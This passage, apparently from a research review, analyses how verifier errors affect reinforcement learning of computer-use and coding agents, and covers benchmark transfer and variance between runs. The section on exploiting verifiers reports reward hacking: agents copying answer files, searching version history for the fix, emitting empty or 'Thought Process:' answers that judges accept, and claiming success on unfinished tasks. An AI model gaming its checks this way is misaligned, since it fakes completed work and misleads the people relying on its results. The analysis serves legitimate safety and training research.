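Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of failed attempts and rejects a share b of successful ones, and that nothing else about an attempt affects its chance of an error. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the verifier correctly accepts p(1 − b) of all attempts and wrongly accepts (1 − p)a. Adding these gives

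average measured reward = a + (1 − a − b)p

The first term, a, doesn't depend on how good the agent is, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. The agent learns only from the second term, which is its true success rate times 1 − a − b. Statisticians call 1 − a − b Youden's index, or J. If a and b are both 0.2, J is 0.6, so when the true success rate rises, the measured reward rises by only 60% as much. If a + b is 1, the verdicts carry no information. If it is above 1, failures get more reward than successes on average, and training makes the agent worse.

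Rosset and colleagues measured a and b for two verifiers on 140 runs. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o had a = 0.45 and b = 0.24, and the Universal Verifier had a = 0.01 and b = 0.32. The table shows how each would judge 1,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

| Judge | J | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Real successes among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 152 | 360 | 30% |
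| Universal Verifier | 0.67 | 136 | 8 | 94% |

Training the agent to imitate the attempts that WebVoyager accepted would mean training it mostly on failures. GRPO would still push the agent in the right direction, but with a signal about 31% as strong as a perfect verifier's. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards lowers that figure to about 25% and raises the Universal Verifier's from 67% to about 76%.

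The best verifier for imitation isn't always the best for GRPO. When Rosset and colleagues switched WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2, its J on the 140 runs fell from 0.45 to 0.36 because it rejected many more successes. But if 20% of attempts succeed, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes would rise from 43% to 61%. The GPT-5.2 version is clearly better for choosing attempts to imitate, but the two would be about equally useful under GRPO.

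### How errors make the agent stop too soon

Random errors also distort the stopping rule derived earlier. In the example used there, more work raised the chance that the task was complete from q = 0.8 to s = 0.95, for a penalty of c = 0.06. An imperfect verifier shrinks the gain from continuing from s − q to J × (s − q), but the penalty stays the same because it is based on the step count, which verifier errors don't affect.

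| Verifier | Measured gain from continuing | Penalty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.150 | 0.06 | continuing |
| Universal Verifier | 0.101 | 0.06 | continuing |
| WebVoyager | 0.047 | 0.06 | stopping |

An agent trained on WebVoyager's verdicts would therefore learn to skip a check that is worth making. A developer who knows J can fix this by multiplying the step penalty by J, which lowers the penalty here to about 0.019.

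However, J may be lower for unfinished tasks than for failures in general, because model judges tend to accept an agent's claim of success. If WebVoyager accepted 80% of unfinished attempts that end with this claim, a + b would be 1.04 for those attempts. Continuing the task would then lower the average reward even without a step penalty.

### Evidence that training survives random errors

The formula's predictions hold up well in coding. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

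| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of the correct programs the model wrote. When J was slightly below zero, the model lost almost all of its ability.

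The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. This is probably because correct programs were rare at first. With a 70% false positive rate, the verifier would initially accept about 74% of all programs, and only about 17% of those would be correct. With a 70% false negative rate, it would accept few programs, but all of them would be correct.

Rad and colleagues argue that random error slows learning but doesn't change the final success rate, as long as J is positive. Their theory predicts that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. But the experiment ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it doesn't show that they would catch up. The theory does, however, predict a lower final success rate when training penalizes drift from a reference model, as standard GRPO does, because the weakened reward can't move the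 model as far against the penalty.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report similar tolerance on another set of Python problems. When they reversed every verdict in 20% of groups, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score stayed within one point of the score from clean training. At 30%, it was two points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. The 95% interval for the 20% result runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point.

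Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It exactly reverses that group's update, so if 20% of groups push the wrong way and 80% the right way, 60% of the signal remains. Errors on single attempts can instead change the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of attempts individually, the best score was 3.6 points lower than with clean training, compared with 0.9 points lower when they reversed whole groups.

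Tolerance for verifier error also depends on the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a mathematics experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Even a large gain doesn't prove that the model learned anything from a noisy reward. In another mathematics study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Results from a single model family are therefore weak evidence that training tolerates noise.

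### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, they can undo the average effect of random errors. The equation above can be turned around to give

corrected reward = (measured reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With WebVoyager's rates, an accepted attempt gets a corrected reward of 1.77 and a rejected one gets −1.45. The average corrected reward then equals the true success rate, and the gain from continuing in the stopping example returns to 0.15. But the gap between the two rewards is more than three times as large as before. Each wrong verdict therefore has more influence, and the developer needs more attempts to average out the errors.

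*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction of this kind in mathematics. It also tested a second method that needs only the false negative rate and was more stable when errors were frequent. The second method estimates that rate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to another verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, this method raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

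These corrections assume that a judge is equally likely to reject any success and equally likely to accept any failure. A computer-use judge would then accept an empty spreadsheet as often as one with a single wrong figure, which is unlikely. Adding more judges doesn't help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

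### When errors follow a pattern

Verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on what the agent did. A simplified example shows why these are worse than random errors. Suppose an agent starts with a 20% success rate and repeatedly imitates the attempts that the WebVoyager judge accepts. The judge accepts 45% of failures, and each round of training makes the agent reproduce exactly the mix of attempts it imitated.

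In one version, the judge's errors are random. In the other, the judge always accepts one kind of failure, which makes up 45% of all failures at first, and always rejects the rest. In both versions, the judge randomly rejects 24% of successes.

| Rounds of training | Success rate, random errors | Success rate, one kind of failure always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
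| 2 | 42% | 24% |
| 3 | 55% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 16% |

Both versions start with the same measured verifier error rates and give the same result in the first round. But in the systematic version, the only failures left after that round are ones the verifier always accepts, so its false positive rate rises from 45% to 100% and J falls below zero.

A low initial rate doesn't prevent this. If the Universal Verifier's 1% false positive rate came entirely from one kind of failure that it always accepted, those failures would outnumber successes after nine rounds, because the verifier accepts only 68% of successes. In practice, the agent might learn to avoid the false negatives, which would slow or prevent the decline.

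In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect in arithmetic. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, introducing one flaw at a time into a correct verifier. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning. But when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost nothing (0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi).

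The harm came from the behaviour that accompanied the trigger word. The model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, since it couldn't run the code. When the trigger was "Certainly" instead, the model mostly put the word in front of sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once every answer contains the trigger, all of them earn the same reward and learning stops. The outcome therefore depends on how often the model already produces the trigger and on whether the accompanying behaviour helps or hurts.

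Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm. When a verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, the model's accuracy levelled off. When the verifier accepted such answers on only one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at the start but the model ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

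Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved. A similar error arises in computer use when a developer rewards individual steps only if they match a recorded demonstration, since several actions may advance the task (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). An agent that saves a file with a keyboard shortcut gets no reward if the person in the demonstration used the menu. It can still learn to use the menu, so it loses more flexibility than ability. But if a verifier rejects every attempt at one kind of task, the agent learns nothing from those tasks.

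### How agents exploit real verifiers

Computer-use agents already exploit flaws of this kind. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It found the file of expected answers, copied the text into its own reports and passed without doing the analysis. With weak checks, a blank template or an unedited original file can also score more than 80%. Other weak checks give credit for listing numbers without labels or for copying the instruction into the document.

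Submitting an unedited file is also the easiest way to stop too early, because the agent only has to issue `done()` on the first screen. If that gets a reward of 0.8 while real attempts at a difficult task average 0.6, GRPO will train the agent to stop immediately.

Shi and colleagues recommend recalculating the results from the agent's submission instead of rewarding similarity to a reference file. They also search the record of the run for evidence of cheating, such as opening the answer file. Weak checks and cheating are separate problems, since a weak check can benefit an agent that isn't cheating, and an agent that cheats can pass even a strong check. They don't report how common the exploits are or whether training made them more frequent.

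An exploit can spread quickly during training. In Snowflake's Arctic-SWE project, coding agents had to fix bugs in software whose version history contained the fix. During one reinforcement learning run, the share of attempts that searched this history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates. Snowflake now removes the history and blocks network access. Developers of computer-use agents can similarly keep answer files off the machine the agent operates.

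Model judges have loopholes too. Gupta and Joshi describe a text model that learned to answer almost every question with only "Thought Process:", because its judge accepted it. In mathematics experiments with another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

An agent can also learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In a coding experiment described in the survey, six models first imitated a set of attempts, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The remedy was to filter the imitation data by whether each attempt had really succeeded rather than by the flawed reward.

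Verifiers may also become less accurate as agents improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. The test involved no training, but it suggests that an error rate measured before training may underestimate the error rate later.

### Do false positives set a ceiling?

One strong result with natural errors supports the view that noise averages out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same 250 tasks with two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and accepted some wrong programs every time they appeared. The other set had about 105 tests per task.

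In the main experiment, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. Zhang ruled out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Most of the others were disputed cases or had failed the stricter tests because those tests were faulty. The share of false positives didn't grow during training.

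The errors were systematic, but the models apparently found no way to exploit them. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task probably teaches the model little it can use on another. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps.

In Snowflake's experiments, by contrast, reducing verifier error improved training. Its researchers had an agent write a plausible but wrong repair for each of 17,861 coding tasks, and the tests accepted 5,351 of these repairs, about 30%. They then strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks and trained one copy of a model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests performed better at every checkpoint, and after 200 steps it was better than the other model was at any point in 350 steps.

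The original tests also made the model look more capable. After 250 steps, it passed every attempt on 40.9% of tasks under the original tests, but on only 29.0% under the stronger ones. Once every attempt at a task passed, the model stopped learning from it, in some cases before it could actually do the task. False positives can limit how much the model learns in this way, and they would do so on the expense-copying task described earlier, because its check never compares the amounts with the PDF.

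Snowflake's tasks are closer to computer use than Zhang's, because the agent works through many steps and has more ways to produce work that only looks finished. But they are still coding tasks, and 350 training steps are too few to show whether the gap is permanent.

A wrong answer key can have a similar effect. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) shows that the supposedly incorrect data in some earlier robustness studies contained correct answers. Models trained on truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. Human errors in a database-query dataset lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Newer training algorithms did no better than basic GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of the corrections described above also failed on these labels, even with the true error rates.

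In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using the correct verifier once every ten steps overcame most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The model usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A computer-use developer could try the same approach by mixing tasks that have tested state checks with tasks on live websites that only a judge can grade. This might work less well than in arithmetic, because the state checks and the judge would grade different tasks.

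The evidence supports the view that random verifier errors average out during training, while errors that an agent can easily reproduce put a ceiling on its performance. The most common error of computer-use judges is accepting an unfinished task that the agent says is finished. This error seems easy to reproduce, because every agent can make that claim. For these agents, a few false positives that always reward the same behaviour are probably more dangerous than many scattered ones.

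### An experiment that would decide it

Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier error affects the training of agents that work through many steps. Some of the computer-use experiments described earlier, such as *VeriCUA*'s, change only the verifier. But VeriCUA's verifiers differed in both the number and kind of errors they made, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

A decisive experiment would add a reward with random errors. Developers would train the same computer-use agent in three ways on tasks with carefully tested state checks, and use those checks to measure each version's true success throughout training.

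| Reward during training | If errors average out | If false positives set a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| State check | highest success | highest success |
| State check, with random flips at the judge's initial error rates | slower, but reaches a similar level | slower, but reaches a similar level |
| Model judge | about the same as random flips | levels off lower or declines while the judge's reward rises |

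Training would have to continue until the curves flatten, since a short run can't show whether the judge's errors only slow learning or also limit the final level of performance. It should also use several random seeds and more than one model family, with no penalty for drift from a reference model, because that penalty can lower the final level even when errors are random. As Gupta and Joshi recommend, the developers should measure the judge's error rates on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training. They should count premature stops separately. If the judge-trained agent stops early more often than the one trained with random flips, it has learned to exploit the judge's tendency to accept its announcements.

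## Whether training carries over to other tasks and software

Nobody can train an agent on every program its users have, so what it learns on some programs has to work on others. Some developers expect an agent trained on enough different applications to pick up general skills, such as recognizing a confirmation page on a site it has never visited. Others suspect that much of the reported progress comes from fitting agents to small, fixed sets of tasks.

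Both can be partly right, because a new task in familiar software is a much easier test than a task in an unfamiliar program, and an agent may pass the first but fail the second.

### Training on more applications

Wang and colleagues, who built the CUA-Gym tasks, ran the most direct test of breadth. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to imitate different selections of Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful attempts in CUA-Gym's mock web applications.

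| Training set | Applications | Attempts in total | Attempts per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Middle | 80 | 3,000 | about 38 |
| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Training on 80 applications instead of 10, with the same amount of data, improved the OSWorld-Verified score only modestly. Doubling the number of attempts across the 80 applications helped much more.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a fixed amount of data is somewhat more useful when it covers more applications. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion, that more data can't replace more varied data, because they never trained a model on 6,000 attempts in only 10 applications. They also used imitation, because repeating reinforcement learning for each set would have required too many resources, so the effect of breadth on reinforcement learning is still unknown.

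The modest gain is still encouraging because the training used mock websites, while the test mostly used desktop programs. The breadth of the training seems to have helped with software quite unlike those websites.

The main CUA-Gym models, which did use reinforcement learning, also improved on unfamiliar websites, but by less than on OSWorld-Verified.

| Model | Gain on OSWorld-Verified | WebArena before | WebArena after | Gain on WebArena |
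|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7.6 points | 40.8% | 44.5% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10.4 points | 54.0% | 56.0% | 2.0 points |

The agents had trained on some of the programs in OSWorld-Verified, though not on its tasks. For example, the smaller model practised on LibreOffice Calc, which was among the areas where it improved most. The training set included shopping sites, but none of the sites in WebArena. The smaller model's gain on WebArena was about half its gain on OSWorld-Verified, and the larger model's was about a fifth. We would expect smaller gains on WebArena if part of the training is specific to the software. The WebArena gains are also small enough to be uncertain. If the test used all 812 tasks, a gain of two points is about 16 tasks.

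*VeriCUA* tested a different kind of transfer by training its agent on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involve a single application and holding back 74 that involve several. The number of held-back tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 13 (17.57%) to 17 (22.97%). On the tasks it had practised, the number rose from 110 to 115.

The gain wasn't limited to practised tasks, which is a good sign. But four tasks is a small number, and agents trained on two other reward sources gained two of those four. The held-back tasks also come from the same benchmark and run on the same kind of desktop, so they test whether an agent can combine familiar operations more than whether it can handle new software.

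Some of what a verifier learns on one platform carries over to others, but how much varies between models. *VeriCUA* trained its Judge only on desktop tasks, then also tested it on phones and websites. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter Judge's agreement with the executable checks by about 8 points on desktop tasks but only about 1 on the web. A 2-billion-parameter version kept more of its gain, improving by 11.35 points on desktop tasks, 7.50 on mobile and 7.00 on the web.

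### A script that never looks at the screen

The strongest argument for the sceptics comes from *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a paper led by Pierluca D'Oro at Meta. His team ran a leading model on a benchmark and recorded one successful attempt at each task it solved. They then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the recorded clicks and typing without using any input from the screen.

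| Benchmark | Source model | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of its 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script works on the first two benchmarks because each task always starts from the same state. If the files, windows and buttons are in the same places, the same clicks produce the same result. The script can score higher than the model it came from because it contains only the model's successful attempts.

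We can calculate how well such a script should do. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. A script that replays a recording of the successful attempt then works every time. Averaged over all tasks, the script's expected success rate equals pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. *VeriCUA* reports its agent's results as pass@4. The rise from 13 to 17 held-back tasks therefore shows that the trained agent can find a solution to more of them, but not that it would complete them reliably on the first try.

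D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to prevent this kind of replay. It has 15 Android apps and 387 kinds of task, and varies the details of the request, the data in the app, the app's appearance and the starting screen. A payment task might be to send $50 to Alice in one run and $200 to Bob in another, with different contacts in the list. The script still succeeded at tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place, but it failed almost every task that depended on the data.

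Of the ten other benchmarks that D'Oro and colleagues reviewed, only OpenApps varied two or more of these factors independently, and OSWorld varied none.

The experiment shows that an agent can score high on a fixed benchmark without understanding what is on the screen. But the script had recordings of successful runs on the test tasks, so its score doesn't show that trained agents work the same way. A trained agent could benefit as the script did only if its training included those tasks or close copies of them. The argument is therefore strongest against high scores from models with unknown training data, and weaker against *VeriCUA*'s gain on held-out tasks.

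Real agents are nevertheless sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Claude's success rate on a given task moved by 16 points on average when only the app's appearance changed, and by 14 points when only the starting screen changed. Some of this movement is noise, because each success rate comes from a limited number of attempts, but it still suggests that a score from one fixed setup is limited evidence of how well an agent will do in others.

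Reinforcement learning can also encourage an agent to look at the screen less often. During training on CUA-Gym, the smaller model began to issue several actions at once, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and then PDF, and its runs became 33–45% shorter. Wang and colleagues found that it grouped predictable actions and still paused for dialogs and pages that had to load. But the grouped actions depend on menus behaving as they did in training.

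The replay script stops at the right moment on OSWorld because the recording ends there, without checking whether the task is complete. An agent that had learned only how long each task usually takes could also appear to stop well on a fixed benchmark. Task lengths are harder to learn in CUA-Gym's mock applications, because the same mail program can start with an empty inbox, a few urgent messages or a large backlog.

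### From a corrected step to a completed task

Learning the right action on one screen doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete more tasks. Sahu and Pandey tested this by running their trained agents on whole tasks and grading the results with database checks. Each agent worked on the same replica site it had been trained on, so the test measures whether a corrected step improves the whole task but doesn't measure transfer to new software.

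| Site | Action the agent was trained to take | Successes before training | Successes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Type the note | 0 of 15 | 8 of 20 |
| Fiverr | Stop after the order | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Shopify | Fill in the merchant name | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Training helped on LinkedIn because the missing note was the only thing preventing success. A task's success rate is roughly the product of the agent's chances of completing each required step, so if only one step has a chance of zero, improving that step raises the success rate. On Shopify, the merchant name was one of several fields the agent had to fill in, and other failures kept the success rate at zero.

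For stopping, the equivalent calculation is

task success = chance of finishing the work × chance of then stopping before spoiling it

The untrained agent had sometimes placed a second order in the earlier attempts on Fiverr, but it never did in this test. All three of its failures were incomplete checkouts, so the second factor was already 1 and better stopping could not have raised its success rate. The study therefore did not show that teaching an agent to stop raises task success. Its one positive result, on LinkedIn, came from teaching the agent to type a note.

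The coding agents that Yang, Xue and colleagues trained to stop also became cheaper to run, but no more successful. Learning when to stop is still valuable because it can reduce wasted steps and accidental purchases. But it can raise task success only in runs that would otherwise fail because of a bad ending, which made up at least 6.5% of all attempts in the study of blind users described earlier.

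Sahu and Pandey report a p-value of 0.006 for the LinkedIn result, meaning that a difference this large would rarely occur by chance if training had no effect. That value is too low, because they added attempts on LinkedIn only after an effect had appeared, partly to reach statistical significance. The effect is probably still real, because 8 out of 20 against 0 out of 15 is a large difference. But the 20 attempts seem to have tested a single trained agent, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

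The two null results are even less certain. The Fiverr comparison used five attempts per agent, too few to detect most improvements. Even five successes out of five by the trained agent would have given a p-value of 0.17. On Shopify, zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%.

### From short tasks to long ones

Most of the tasks in these experiments take a person a few minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on much longer work. The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Leading agents need more than 300 steps per task, up from about 30.

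In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads a tutorial, finds the right amount among several receipts, and traces the order through an email account and a bank's website. While it works, a new email changes what it has to do. It also finds an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the benchmark provides a simulated user who can answer questions.

Stopping is harder in this setting because a late message can reopen work that seemed finished. Another task asks the agent to select a hotel suite and stop before the user enters personal information. An agent that has learned to continue until it reaches a confirmation page would continue past that point.

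When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of the new benchmark's tasks. Longer tasks are harder even for an agent with perfectly general skills, so the types of failure are more informative about transfer than the gap in scores. The agents could operate the software and write code, but they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Skill at individual operations had carried over to long tasks better than the ability to keep track of what remained to be done.

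Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines the launch result with later ones from Steel.dev, a company that runs a leaderboard for the benchmark. The partial score is the average share of credit earned per task.

| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | original version |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | about $15.70 per task |
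| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | offline tasks in the August version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August version, with modified tasks and grading |

The different conditions make close comparisons unreliable, but full completion has clearly improved, roughly doubling. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

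A model can earn a high partial-credit score and still leave many tasks unfinished. Claude Fable 5.1 earns more than three quarters of the available credit but finishes fewer than half of the tasks.

Little room for improvement remains on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Both scores are well above human performance on the original OSWorld. Snorkel AI reports results for the newest models on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 passes 46.9%.

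These scores can't show how much of the improvement comes from training that carries over, because a better harness can also raise them. *LongHorizon-Harness* divides a long task among three roles: a manager chooses the next piece of work, an executor does it, and an auditor inspects the result but can't change it. The manager ends the task only when the audited results meet the original request. With this harness and no further training, Qwen 3.7-Plus went from completing 2.8% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks to 8.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of them.

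Agents' performance also still varies between platforms. OS-Omni, a benchmark from November 2026, tests agents on long tasks in Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and web browsers. Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents still perform much less consistently than people across the six.

### How to test stopping in unfamiliar software

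None of these experiments shows whether an agent that learns to stop correctly in one application will also do so in another. To find out, developers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks in the same applications, give only one copy examples of when to stop and when to continue, and then test both in applications that neither was trained on.

The starting states should vary, so that an agent can't pass by replaying a recording or stopping after a learned number of steps. DigiWorld removes any starting state in which the task is already complete, because an agent could then pass without doing anything. A test of stopping should include some of these states. For example, if the instruction is to make sure that the account has exactly one order for the Basic logo package, the account could already have exactly one at the start.

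| Starting state | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| There is no order | Place one, confirm it and stop |
| The order form is filled in but not submitted | Submit it, confirm the order and stop |
| The order exists, but the screen shows the home page | Open the order page and stop |
| The order exists, and the screen shows the confirmation | Stop immediately |

A script that replays a purchase would fail in the last two cases by buying a second logo. An agent that always stops early would fail in the first two. The test should also include a baseline that stops after the usual number of steps. If that baseline does as well as the trained agent, the test doesn't measure whether the agent recognizes a finished task.

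Developers could use a time-stamped log of database changes to count premature stops, extra steps and unwanted changes separately, as well as how many tasks succeed.

The test should use tasks on which the untrained agent often gets the ending wrong, to avoid the problem with the Fiverr experiment. Developers should identify these tasks from a separate set of attempts. Otherwise, they may select tasks on which the agent was just unlucky, and its results would improve on the next attempt even without training.

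They should also fix the number of attempts in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task success from 50% to 60%, they would need about 385 attempts per agent, spread over many tasks and applications, whereas Sahu and Pandey's Fiverr comparison had five attempts.

If the agent trained with stopping examples makes fewer stopping errors only in the applications it trained on, it has learned what the end of a task looks like in those programs. It has learned something more general if it also makes fewer in new applications. Even then, task success might not rise, because the remaining failures could occur earlier in the task, as they did on Fiverr.

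## How far reported training gains can be trusted

Hundreds of test attempts can measure one trained agent precisely, but they can't show how well the training method works in general. That agent is only one sample of the method's results, and a second agent trained the same way may behave quite differently.

Sahu and Pandey measured how much this matters for three of the corrections described earlier: stopping on Fiverr, clicking the merchant name field on Shopify and clicking the remote jobs filter on Indeed. For each, they combined three data draws with eight training seeds. A data draw is a fresh batch of the untrained agent's attempts, which supplies the training examples. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training.

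### Where the variation comes from

Sahu and Pandey paired every data draw with every seed, so they could estimate how much each source contributed to the differences in results. They report each contribution as a standard deviation. Squaring these gives variances, which can be added to find each source's share of the total. On Indeed, for example, the data draw has a standard deviation of 0.26, so its variance is 0.068, or 48% of the total variance of 0.140.

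| Source of variation | Stop on Fiverr | Click on Shopify | Click on Indeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data draw | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Remaining difference between runs | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Test frames | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Repeating the same test | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| *Average rate of the correct action* | *0.79* | *0.72* | *0.29* |

The third row covers variation that the draw and the seed don't explain, including small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations and any tendency for a seed to work better with one batch than another. The fourth row reflects differences between the screens used for testing.

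Researchers who repeat their training usually change only the seed, which accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in results here. The random draw of training data matters most on Indeed, where the correction is hardest to teach. Sahu and Pandey attribute this mainly to how many useful examples each batch contains.

This affects how a developer should spend a fixed budget, because averaging runs reduces variation more when each run uses fresh data. On Indeed, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.36, excluding variation from the test frames. Averaging eight runs lowers it to about 0.27 if they share the same data and about 0.13 if each uses fresh data. Drawing eight different samples from a single batch doesn't replace collecting fresh data. When Sahu and Pandey subsampled this way, the measured standard deviation halved, and none of 24 runs scored below 0.10, compared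 with three of ten runs on independent batches.

The 48% is a rough figure because it is based on only three draws. If the values follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be half the one calculated from three draws, or six times as large.

### Two claims that didn't survive replication

Sahu and Pandey had already made this mistake in an early experiment, where a lucky result looked like a clear benefit from more data. They trained the agent to type text and increased the number of training examples from 4 to 16. The share of held-out frames on which it typed rose smoothly from 0.47 to 0.82. When they repeated the experiment with three data seeds, the averages were 0.44 for the smallest set, then 0.25, then 0.40 for the largest.

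The second, more ambitious claim was an earlier draft's conclusion that training couldn't teach the Indeed click at all. Four attempts to train it had produced no correct clicks in 14 tests. If the tests had been independent, the true success rate would be below about 19% with 95% confidence. But tests of the same trained model aren't independent, since a bad training run can make them all fail.

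Five new runs of one of these methods gave rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. A researcher who trained only once could have reported near-complete success or total failure. Two other methods had each scored zero out of five, and Sahu and Pandey now consider those results too weak to show that the methods don't work.

When sampled 20 times per frame, an agent whose training had gone well produced the right click at least once on every frame, which also supports the view that the click is teachable. Changing the number of trainable parameters didn't reliably help. One configuration scored 0.05, then 0.86 when retrained with the same settings.

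### Testing on screens the agent has already seen

Scores can also mislead if the test frames come from the same run as the training frames. Consecutive screenshots of a half-completed form are nearly identical, so a random split would test the agent on near-copies of frames it trained on. The developer should instead assign whole runs to either training or testing.

On the Mercor job application, a single trained agent filled in the headline field on 40% of the training frames. On frames from separate attempts, five training runs averaged 14%, and the best reached 18%. The two results differ in the number of runs as well as the frames, but 40% is far enough above the best of the five runs that testing on the training frames probably explains most of the gap.

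Scoring an agent on its training frames can also produce a misleading pattern. On those frames, the Shopify click scored 0.92 and the Indeed click 0.36, which suggested that the agent learned one kind of click much more easily than the other. On held-out frames, the averages were 0.71 and 0.53, and the runs varied too much to establish a difference. The Indeed score rose partly because the held-out set contained only frames where the agent needed the correction.

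### When a real gain looks like a loss

Sahu and Pandey also estimated how this variation would affect results in other papers. Their example is *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), in which training with a process reward model raised an agent's success rate on AndroidWorld from 32.8% to 40.5%, a gain of 7.7 percentage points.

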